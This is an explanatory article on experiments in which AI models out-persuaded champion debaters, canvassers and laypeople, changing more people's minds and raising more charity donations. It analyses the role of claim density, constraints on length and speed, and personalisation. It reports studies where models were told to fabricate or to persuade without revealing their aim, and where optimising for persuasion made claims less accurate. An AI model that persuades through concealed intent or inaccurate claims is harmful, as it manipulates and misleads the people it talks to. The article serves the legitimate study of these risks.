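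Other parts of the design favoured the humans. The debaters, unlike the AI, had a say over the issues. In the policy experiments, the AI's results included those of GPT-4o, already old by 2026, as well as newer models. Every persuadee was also paid to stay and read, so canvassers did not have to stop people who would otherwise walk past. That is one of the hardest parts of their job, but also one at which they are likely to excel.

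The contest was fair enough to test who is more persuasive in a live, typed conversation between strangers, though the rules on pasting and drafting probably made the humans slower than they needed to be. It did not fairly test canvassing or debating as people practise them.

### Which experts were missing?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their participants as the most prepared, incentivised and expert humans "we could recruit". Many of the most successful persuaders would have been hard to recruit at any price, and some have skills that this experiment could not measure.

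Linch's examples of median professional persuaders include salespeople, marketers and diplomats in negotiations. Examples of the best human persuaders include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion and Donald Trump on television. Linch considers the experimental set-ups "quite contrived" and guesses that AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in this broad sense. That estimate gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the real world than to the experiments, so it is compatible with the AI having won every contest described here.

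Salespeople are the least serious omission, because fundraising is similar to selling. Canvassers approach strangers, deal with objections and ask for money. But a salesperson may also spend weeks with one customer and come back with a different offer. Negotiation is less like the experiment, because negotiators trade concessions to reach an agreement both sides can accept, while a persuader arguing for assisted dying has nothing to trade. Recruiting diplomats to type arguments to survey participants would have tested them on a task that isn't their usual work.

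Politicians would lose much of their influence in an anonymous chat, because it comes from being known. The same is true of anyone the audience already trusts, such as a family doctor, a priest, a union representative or an old friend. These people may be poor debaters and still change minds that no stranger could, because the listener has years of evidence that they are honest or on the same side. To test them, researchers would have to tell persuadees who was speaking, and would then be measuring the effect of the relationship as well as the argument, which is the right thing to measure for many practical questions. The expert comparison holds the relationship constant by pairing strangers, so it doesn't show whether an unfamiliar AI would out-persuade a trusted person.

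The easiest omission to fix would be the lack of people who persuade in writing for a living. Copywriters, online sales agents and digital campaigners already work by typing, and many are used to seeing which messages succeed. If they also lost to the AI when allowed to paste text, having to type would be a much less plausible explanation for the experts' losses.

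## Did AI change more minds than champion debaters and canvassers?

AI changed more minds than every human group in the expert comparison. The table shows Hackenburg and colleagues' results for the policy conversations, before any debater received coaching and with no limits on the AI. Figures are percentage points on the 0–100 agreement scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human group | Group's effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over the group |
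|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Adding the two figures in any row gives the AI's effect, about 12.9 pp. An elite debater's effect was about 64% of the AI's (8.3/12.9), a canvasser's was a little over half, and a random layperson's was 36%. The interval for the AI's lead stays above 3 pp in every row, so chance is a very poor explanation for the lead.

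Every human group moved people further than a neutral chat did. The debaters' effect was nearly double that of the random laypeople, but the difference was only 3.6 percentage points, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions and had competed for almost nine years on average, so it would be hard to recruit a much stronger team.

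The ranking of the human groups is less certain than the AI's lead over them. The intervals for the selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers overlap, and the groups prepared differently. Each debater was paid for about eight hours of research and held about five practice conversations. The canvassers had no paid research time or practice conversations, and unlike the debaters and selected laypeople, they earned no bonus for each conversation. The table therefore doesn't show that canvassing experience helps less with persuasion than debating experience, or that canvassers are no more persuasive than the selected laypeople.

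Earlier studies had found AI and ordinary people about equally persuasive on average, but in this experiment the AI's effect was nearly three times that of the random laypeople. Newer models are probably only part of the reason, since the older GPT-4o also outperformed people. The AI also used tested instructions in live conversations, which many earlier systems did not.

The AI's figures are averages over several models, so someone who picked the best one could expect a larger lead. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the strongest persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also say that Opus 4.6 consistently performed best.

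### Two estimates of the lead over debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's lead over elite debaters at 4.6 pp when they averaged the AI's results over all three policy experiments. The estimate was 6.0 pp (4.6 to 7.4) when they used only the AI conversations from the first experiment, the one in which the debaters took part.

The 6.0 estimate is cleaner because it compares people randomly assigned to a debater or an AI within the same experiment. The 4.6 estimate also includes people who took part months later, when the selection of models had changed, but it uses more data and compares every human group with the same AI average.

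The debaters' pay fits a 6.0 pp lead for the AI better than a 4.6 pp lead. Their bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation, and they would have earned £15 by matching the AI, which implies that they were 57% as effective. A 6.0 pp lead implies 58% (8.3/14.3), and a 4.6 pp lead implies 64%.

The AI's lead over the canvassers would probably be smaller if it were measured only within the canvassers' own experiment. The 5.9 pp lead in the table uses the AI's average effect across all three experiments, which was 12.9 pp. The AI averaged 13.9 pp in the first two, so its effect was presumably lower in the third, where the canvassers took part. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments when they analysed each one separately, so the lead itself isn't in doubt. Its size is uncertain by a point or two, which roughly matches the confidence intervals.

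### Did the averages hide exceptional people?

The AI led by about five points on average, and no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above its 13.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 persuaders. The 43 debaters who returned for coaching have two estimates, one from before coaching and one from after, for a total of 318. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a debater after coaching.

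This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the researchers calculated the estimates. Elite debaters held only about 18 conversations each. With a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented example earlier, the standard error of a debater's average would be about 4.7 points (20/√18).

A method called shrinkage corrects for this noise by pulling each person's raw average toward the average of their group. In its simplest form:

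Estimate = group average + w × (raw average − group average)

w = (spread of true skill)² ÷ [(spread of true skill)² + (standard error)²]

The weight w is close to 1 when people really differ a lot and each has held many conversations, and close to 0 when people are much alike and the data on each are noisy. Teachers do something similar when they don't assume that a student with one perfect quiz is the best in the class.

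Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that true skill varied within the human groups by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp. With a standard error of 4.7 pp, the weight w is 0.49/(0.49 + 22.1), or about 0.02. Even if a debater's persuadees moved by 20 pp on average, the shrunken estimate would be 8.3 + 0.02 × 11.7, or about 8.5 pp. No debater could therefore have reached 13.9 pp, however their conversations went. The highest actual estimate, 9.9 pp, was likewise only 0.2 pp above the average for coached debaters.

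So the finding depends on whether people within each group really were so alike. For the elite debaters, the model's best estimate of the spread was zero, meaning their raw averages differed no more than chance would produce. To be cautious, the researchers instead used the spread of 0.7 from all the groups. With that spread, they estimated a probability below 0.1% that a new persuader from any of the groups would outperform the AI.

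The tournament gives some reason to think the spread is wider. Picking the best one in 13 from a population with a spread of 0.7 pp would raise the average by about 1.3 pp at most, yet the selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 pp. Skill may not account for all of that gap, because the selected laypeople also earned twice the hourly pay, had four days' notice of the issues and had practised in about 13 tournament conversations. But even if the true spread among debaters were 2 pp, a debater would have to be 2.8 standard deviations above the debaters' average to match the AI. About one in 400 would be that good, assuming skill follows a bell curve. A rare genius might not fit the curve, and the calculation doesn't cover people unlike those recruited, such as the famous politicians and diplomats whom Linch counts as the peak of human persuasion.

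Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis without shrinkage, so that each person's estimate depended only on their own conversations. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's (one-sided test, 5% level). If all 318 people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed this test by chance (318 × 0.05). Three is far fewer, so there was no sizeable group of humans at the AI's level.

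Sixteen is a generous benchmark, though, because people who are really several points worse than the AI need much more luck to pass the test. With the 20-point variation assumed above, only about one such estimate in 318 would pass. Three passes could still be luck, but one or two of these people may really have matched the AI. A few hundred new conversations with each of them would settle it.

### Issues and audiences

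The AI led on all ten policy stances, by between 3.0 and 9.6 percentage points, although the debaters had voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Some of the variation between issues is probably chance, because each issue accounts for only about a tenth of the conversations. The estimates also pool laypeople with the other human groups in the first two experiments, so the debaters may have nearly matched the AI on the issue where its lead was smallest.

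The researchers also divided the people being persuaded by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, producing 49 overlapping subgroups. The AI's lead was statistically significant in all but a few of them and ranged from about 3 to 10 percentage points. Its advantage was therefore not limited to a narrow audience, such as young people or those on one side of politics.

After the researchers corrected for testing 14 characteristics, only people's initial agreement with the stance and their prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the lead. The lead was 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th. For prior knowledge, it was 7.0 pp at the 25th percentile and 5.4 pp at the 75th.

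The scale probably explains part of the first difference. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points, so persuaders who could otherwise have moved them by eight or 13 points get the same result. People who already agree may also have heard the best arguments, which would leave the AI less to add. That would fit the AI's smaller lead among people who knew more. But the difference of 1.6 pp is modest, and even well-informed people moved further with the AI.

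A larger lead among sceptics matters more in practice than a larger lead among supporters would, because campaigns most need to change sceptics' minds. The AI converted 48% of initial opponents, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. People near the midpoint may cross it after any conversation because ratings fluctuate, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the 48% itself.

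Although the AI was more persuasive than the humans, just over half of the opponents still did not support the stance after talking to it. People gave their answers straight after the conversation, and the effects of both AI and human persuaders faded substantially over the following months.

### What the result says about debating

The AI beat the champion debaters at persuading members of the public by text, not in a judged debate. The debaters and the AI talked to separate groups of people and never argued with each other.

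In a formal debate, a good opponent changes which arguments work. Someone being persuaded may let a doubtful statistic about the state pension age pass, but a champion debater would probably attack it, and a judge would notice if the AI had no answer. Formal debates also give both sides the same speaking time, whereas the AI could write much more than the humans in the text conversations. Its lead over coached debaters disappeared in a later experiment that limited it to human length and speed.

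*This House Debates AI* is still the most direct evidence on judged debates against experienced humans. In it, Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as its opponents. Current models may well do better than that 2024 model, but AI's defeat of champion debaters in text conversations is only indirect evidence that they would.

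## Why did the AI win, and what closed the gap?

The AI won largely because it could write far more than a person in the same conversation, and the extra text probably helped because it contained more information. The main evidence is the second experiment in the expert comparison, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. Coaching the debaters helped only slightly if at all, but limiting the AI to human length and speed eliminated its lead.

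### Coaching the debaters

The coaching tool showed the 43 returning debaters a history of their results, feedback they had lacked in the first experiment. It also let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have said at key moments. For example, a debater who had defended a higher pension age by appealing to fairness might learn that the AI would have cited four statistics.

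After coaching, the debaters wrote more and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 pp. Even if the gain was real, it closed only about a fifth of the original 5.1 pp gap.

A longer or better course might have helped more, but coaching can only teach people what to write. The debaters' main problem may have been how long writing took, since they averaged about 33 words a minute and couldn't paste in prepared evidence.

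### Slowing down the AI

The researchers based the constrained AI's limits on the debaters' averages in the first experiment, which were 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. The software picked each waiting time at random around the average, so the delay was not always the same. Length was harder to control than delay because the models followed length instructions only loosely. Some consistently wrote too much and others too little.

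The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on the length of its messages so far:

Next target = (goal − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words after 40% of the planned conversations. Its next target is:

(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 27 ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

If the model averages 45 words in the remaining 60% of conversations, its overall average will be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45, or 51 words. The method works best early on, because a model that still averaged 56 words after 90% of the sample would get a target of 6 words, too short for an argument. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words per message, slightly more than intended.

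Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (95% CI −1.7 to +1.6). The interval excludes a lead of 2 pp for either side, so the experiment was large enough to show that the two were closely matched. The unconstrained AI had led the same group by 4.1 pp, so the limits reduced its lead by about that much.

*gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a forum post, describes the result as "more mixed" and adds that it mostly depends on which comparison seems fair. Both comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions. The unconstrained result is the better guide to what AI can do in practice, because anyone using AI to persuade people would let it write at full speed. The constrained result indicates that AI doesn't argue more persuasively than a champion debater when both write the same amount.

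### Claims per conversation

To find out what writing more added, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out every fact-checkable claim in the persuaders' messages and check it by web search. "The state pension age is 66" would count as a claim, whether or not it was true, but "people deserve a decent retirement" would not. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

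Claim density closely tracked persuasion across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments. A line based on the logarithm of claim counts accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects (R² = 0.89). On this line, each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from 6 claims to 12 adds as much as going from 12 to 24. The fit was about as close among the human groups alone (R² = 0.89) and among the AI conditions alone (R² = 0.90), which suggests that claim density wasn't simply a marker for being an AI.

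The researchers also compared AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation. The difference shrank to 0.9 pp when they excluded the constrained AI, and was 1.4 pp in the opposite direction when they included it. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, although the intervals allow for a remaining difference of up to 3 pp.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. If people responded only to sound evidence, it should have predicted persuasion at least as well. False claims may therefore have helped to persuade people too, though mistakes in the automated fact-checking could also have contributed to the difference. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate.

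Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit the same explanation. They rated the constrained AI's arguments about 11.8 points weaker than the unconstrained AI's, and said they learned less from it by about the same margin. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. Persuadees also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, so it did not lose its lead by seeming more machine-like.

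### The study behind the AI's instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues had already proposed this explanation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, their 2025 *Science* study of 19 models. They suggested that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large quantities of information almost instantly. The expert comparison then tested that suggestion with the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study.

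The researchers found that strategy by randomly assigning the AI one of eight sets of instructions in each conversation. The simplest instructions were to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the other person's experiences and listen without judgement (deep canvassing). The most successful instructions were to concentrate on facts and evidence. This information strategy moved people by 10.60 pp, 27% more than the 8.34 pp for the simplest instructions. The next-best strategy beat the simplest instructions by 1.37 pp, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instructions.

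These comparisons show which strategies work for AI, but not which work for human persuaders. A story about losing a parent may persuade less when it comes from an AI that has had no such experience. The ranking also applies only to attitudes, since information was the weakest strategy for getting signatures in the later petition experiments.

Under the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the study's randomised conditions, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, or 75% among models trained for conversation by their developers. The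 44% is well below the 0.89 from the expert comparison. The two analyses aren't identical, but the difference suggests that the closer fit in the expert comparison may partly reflect its small number of conditions.

Personalisation mattered much less. Simon notes that people have worried about it since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to target voters using personal data. The researchers gave some of the AI models a participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others using nine further pieces of demographic and political information. On average this added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp. The result shows that giving a conversational AI a file of personal data adds little. Tailoring an argument to the listener may still help, because even without a profile the AI can respond to whatever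 the person has just said.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.59 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes made after that initial training could matter more. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points. The reward model in the first row is a second AI that predicts how persuasive each of at least 12 draft replies would be and selects the one with the highest prediction.

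| Change to the AI | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Adding a reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. This at least matched the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need access to the largest models.

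The changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims accurate. But the information strategy made both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 less accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options would produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

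Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Instructing Llama to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to supply more facts starts including less reliable ones, which still exposes the person being persuaded to false claims.

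Newer models may supply still more information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the *Science* study's persuasion instructions and 60 of its issues. Its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the original study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the experiment did not compare models directly, and the 0.70 average includes many small, older models.

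### How strong is the case for claim density?

The constraint shows convincingly that length and speed together gave the AI its lead. It doesn't show that claims were the reason, because it changed length, delay and content all at once. Seven replies at 92 seconds each would keep a persuadee waiting almost 11 minutes, so some may have become bored or distracted. The debaters imposed similar waits, which makes the tie a fair comparison, but the waiting itself could have removed part of the AI's advantage.

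No one randomly assigned the number of claims, either. A persuadee who is interested in the Parthenon Marbles may ask several questions, hear a dozen facts in reply and change their view a lot, but they might have changed it nearly as much after hearing three. Comparing averages for whole conditions removes much of this problem, but the conditions also differ in other ways. The models that make the most claims may also write better, and the debaters differ from the random laypeople in far more than the number of facts they cite.

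The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 conditions, but if these were independent observations, its 95% interval would be about 0.67 to 0.97, so the relationship would be strong even at the low end. The separate figure for humans is much weaker evidence, because a line through a handful of groups can fit well by chance.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 pp, but the drop was only about 4.1 pp. This would fit a logarithmic scale, on which each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each halving reduced the effect by roughly 2.5 pp. At that rate, coached debaters would have needed about three times as many claims to match the unconstrained AI. If the number of claims rose in proportion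 to the number of words, they would have had to write about 100 words a minute, faster than most people can type even without stopping to think.

The reward model's results fit the claim-density account poorly, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite them in support. The reward model raised the number of claims open models made by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that increase would explain about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. An extra claim may persuade more when a model makes few of them, but the reward model was probably also choosing replies that were better in some other way, such as relevance or clarity.

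*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of facts from the effect of length. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. An ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. Other participants talked to an AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

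For another group, the researchers told the AI to be as brief as it could while remaining persuasive. It used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, and brevity did not detectably weaken the effect. The AI had mostly cut rapport-building and kept its evidence.

This is good evidence that AI needs facts and arguments to change this kind of belief, but only weak evidence that their quantity doesn't matter. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, and at 2.5 points per halving, cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by only about 1.4 points. The constraint cut them by two-thirds. Conspiracy theories also differ from policy questions, because a single well-chosen fact can remove the main reason for believing a conspiracy theory but can't settle whether to keep the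 monarchy.

Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Coached debaters tied with the constrained AI, which is consistent with that, but the tie came from restricting the AI's evidence rather than giving the debaters more.

### Other explanations for the advantage of writing more

Even if claims were responsible, making more of them may have worked by raising the chance of hitting on the one that matters to a particular listener, rather than by informing people. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being that one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 46% with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²), 85% with 37 and 98% with 74, so the benefit of adding claims shrinks much as it did in the experiments. Costello and colleagues likewise suspect that the right counterevidence may matter more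 than the amount. If so, an AI that knew what a listener cared about should be able to persuade with fewer claims, and personalisation should help a lot. It helped only slightly in the *Science* study, even when the AI had the participants' own reasons for their views, but perhaps people can't say in advance what would change their minds.

People may also treat the quantity of evidence as a sign of its quality. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion, people who care about an issue tend to weigh the arguments, while people who don't care rely on cues such as how many arguments there are. Many persuadees were paid to discuss an issue they had not chosen, so some probably relied on such cues. This would help explain why counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit. The partner ratings can't show whether this happened, because people may say they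 learned a lot simply because they read a lot.

Many claims made at once are also hard to answer. Competitive policy debaters exploit this by speaking extremely fast, since judges may treat an unanswered argument as conceded. A persuadee who receives six claims in one message might dispute the weakest and leave the other five unanswered. The software ended a conversation only after four minutes of inactivity, but few people will spend that long composing a rebuttal in a paid survey. The constrained AI gave persuadees fewer claims to answer and more time to think of objections while they waited for its replies.

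Confident language could also contribute. In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, words expressing total certainty seemed to explain part of Claude's lead over paid humans. Models usually state precise figures in confident language, so messages with more claims tend to sound more certain. Shorter messages leave less room for phrases such as "there is no doubt".

Neither fatigue nor waiting time explains the AI's advantage. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row and, unlike the AI, could get tired, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuaders did not become less effective as they went on. People assigned to a human persuader also waited longer for a partner, which might have irritated them before the conversation began, but the wait did not affect the AI's advantage.

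An experiment could separate most of the remaining explanations by varying length and delay independently and giving the AI a fixed number of claims. Some of those claims could be true but irrelevant. If they persuaded people as well as the relevant claims did, the AI's advantage would come more from seeming well informed than from giving people relevant information.

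## Did AI raise more money than professional fundraisers?

AI raised more money than professional canvassers, although the sums were pennies from a £1 bonus. In the last of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI's lead on attitudes gave little reason to expect this, because how well an AI changes what people think does not seem to predict how well it gets them to act.

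### The donation experiment

In the experiment, software randomly matched 2,888 people with Claude, one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Each person took part only once. After the conversation, they could give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of five turns and 10 minutes.

The researchers instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, such as how many meals a pound buys, rather than how many children are hungry. They chose this "impact-efficacy" strategy because it had worked in their earlier petition experiments.

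Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, which would come to £147 over 1,000 conversations. Compared with 1,000 neutral chats, Claude would raise an extra £213 and the canvassers an extra £66.

Claude's partners were 6.0 percentage points more likely to donate than the canvassers' partners (95% CI 2.6 to 9.5), and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average (10.0 to 15.8). Six extra donors per hundred people can add at most 6 pence per person, if each gives the whole £1, so more than half of the 14.7-pence gap must come from larger gifts. The 12.9-pence difference may understate Claude's effect on gift size, because the extra donors were presumably among the more reluctant, and reluctant donors tend to give less, which would have lowered the average.

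After the conversation, people rated their partners on seven mechanisms that might lead someone to donate, such as stirring emotion or making them expect to regret not giving. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The largest difference, 15.0 points on a 100-point scale, was for helping people form a concrete plan to act. These ratings are poor evidence of how Claude succeeded, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it more highly, and Claude also scored higher on empathy and enjoyment.

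Nor does the experiment show whether Claude won by writing more, because the researchers did not test a constrained AI on donations.

### Two versions of the result

The June 2026 version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 pence for Claude and 6.4 pence for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8 pence. The ratio was 2.7, which early coverage rounded to "nearly three times". The November revision reports effects of 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of 3.2, and the abstract now says "more than 3x".

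The main text of the revised paper doesn't explain the change. The experiment had ended by May, so new conversations can't be the reason. The change probably concerns the Claude conversations, or how the statistical model treated them, because Claude's effect rose by 4.1 pence and the canvassers' by only 0.2. A correction to the control group's average would have moved both by the same amount. Claude outperformed the canvassers in both versions, but the gap grew by more than a third for unexplained reasons, so the gap's exact size calls for some caution.

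### What "three times" means

Claude raised more money than the canvassers, but the ratio between their effects is much less certain. The canvassers' effect has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If Claude's effect was 21.3 pence, that interval puts the ratio between 1.8 and 14. In the June version, the canvassers' interval began at 0.0, so the ratio had practically no upper limit.

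Errors in the control group also affect the ratio but not the gap. If the people who had a neutral chat happened to give 3 pence more than such people normally would, the true effects would be 24.3 and 9.6 pence, a ratio of 2.5. If they gave 3 pence less than normal, the true effects would be 18.3 and 3.6 pence, a ratio of 5.1. The gap is 14.7 pence in both cases, so it is the better number to quote.

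The threefold ratio compares the *extra* donations Claude and the canvassers each produced, beyond what people would have given after a neutral chat. Claude didn't collect three times as much money in total. The table uses three invented baselines to show how the ratio of total donations depends on what people would have given anyway.

| Given after a neutral chat (invented) | Total with a canvasser | Total with Claude | Ratio of totals |
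|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 16.6p | 31.3p | 1.9 |
| 30p | 36.6p | 51.3p | 1.4 |
| 50p | 56.6p | 71.3p | 1.3 |

The ratio of Claude's effect to the canvassers' is 3.2 in every row. This ratio is the right measure of persuasive skill because it excludes money that people would have given anyway. A charity's income includes that money, so it would grow by much less than a factor of three if the charity switched to a persuader that was "three times as effective".

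### The cost of raising a pound

The experiment tested skill, and it would have lost money as a fundraising operation. A canvasser could hold at most six ten-minute conversations an hour, raising about 40p in extra donations (6 × 6.6p), but the researchers paid £140 for that hour. Claude would have lost money even if it had cost nothing to run, because six ten-minute conversations would raise an extra £1.28, while participants earned about £12 an hour for taking part.

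Real fundraising involves larger gifts. The donors AppcoUK had signed up for Save the Children gave an average of £36.50 each, but participants in the experiment could give at most £1. The researchers had also given participants that £1 a few minutes earlier, and people may give away a small windfall more easily than money they already had.

A conversation with an AI would presumably cost far less than one with a canvasser. But a charity also has to find people willing to spend ten minutes discussing a donation, whereas the experiment paid its participants. If people ignore a chatbot more readily than a person in the street, an AI that is more persuasive in conversation could still raise less money.

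### Signatures, donations and clicks

Hackenburg and colleagues had already run two petition experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, to test whether AI can prompt action. Neither involved human persuaders. The researchers instructed the AI models to get people to sign a petition without revealing that they were trying to persuade them. The table shows the AI's effect compared with a neutral chat.

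| Action | Experiment | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | First | +12.8 pp |
| Signing the petition | Second | +19.7 pp |
| Donating from a bonus to the organisation behind the petition | First | +4.9 pp of the bonus |
| Keeping a donation with that organisation instead of switching to another charity | First | +11.3 pp |
| Choosing that organisation to receive a 25p donation | Second | +6.1 pp |
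| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to earn it money | First | +2.3 clicks |

The last result is fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The other results were fairly consistent across causes.

The AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier randomised experiments on petition signing. The earlier studies varied widely, though, and participants in the AI study were paid to listen first, unlike people asked to sign in the street.

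AI increased donations by 4.9 pp of the bonus in the first petition experiment, compared with 21.3 pp in the fundraising experiment. This is most likely because the AI in the petition experiment was asking for signatures, whereas Claude's whole task in the fundraising experiment was to get people to donate. The newer model, the different instructions and the appeal of Save the Children may also have contributed. An AI that succeeds in getting people to take one action won't necessarily do much to increase another, even for the same organisation.

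### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second petition experiment randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Two of these were to give facts about the issue, which had worked best for changing attitudes, and to give the impact information that Claude later used for fundraising. Five others were to arouse people's empathy and outrage, help them plan when and how they would act, describe them as people who act on their values, lead them from small commitments to larger ones, and have them imagine regretting inaction. The eighth gave the AI descriptions of the other seven and let it choose among them as the conversation went on.

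| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all seven | +23.7 pp |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Small commitments, then larger ones | +20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | +16.2 pp |

The remaining four strategies fell between the last two rows. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone would often produce differences of 2 or 3 points, so the order of the top three could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is harder to attribute to chance.

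The choice of strategy mattered far more for attitudes. The effect on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies that barely changed what people thought still won many signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that anyone using AI to prompt action should focus less on finding the right technique than on getting people to talk to it at all.

### Why attitudes and actions came apart

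The amount people said they had learned from the AI predicted how much it changed their attitudes, but not whether it got them to sign. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first petition experiment, average reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and −0.15 with the effect on signing, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlations in the second experiment were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

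AI's success at fundraising complicates the explanation of why it beat the debaters. If AI changes minds by supplying large amounts of information, and information does little to prompt action, its advantage might have disappeared in fundraising, but it didn't. Perhaps information about what a donation achieves works differently from information about an issue. Or perhaps Claude was better than the canvassers at several things, as the ratings suggest, and its speed gave it time to do more of them.

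Noise could have hidden a real link between learning and signing. Each of the 15 combinations included only about 430 people, so chance could have moved its signing rate by a couple of points. But there were enough data to find a very close link between learning and attitudes, and two experiments found no link between learning and action.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Changing an opponent's mind is a different task from getting a supporter to act. In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

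An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people rate their support for a petition from 1 to 7, and few will sign unless they are at 6 or above. A conversation that moves someone from 2 to 4 has changed their mind a lot, but they still won't sign. Someone who starts at 7 can't move any higher but may never have got round to signing, and a short conversation that ends with a link could be enough to get them to sign. A survey of attitudes would show an effect only from the first conversation, and a count of signatures only from the second.

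The researchers checked whether a ceiling effect explained the split and concluded that it did not. The pattern also fits how political campaigns usually work, with persuading people and turning out supporters treated as separate jobs.
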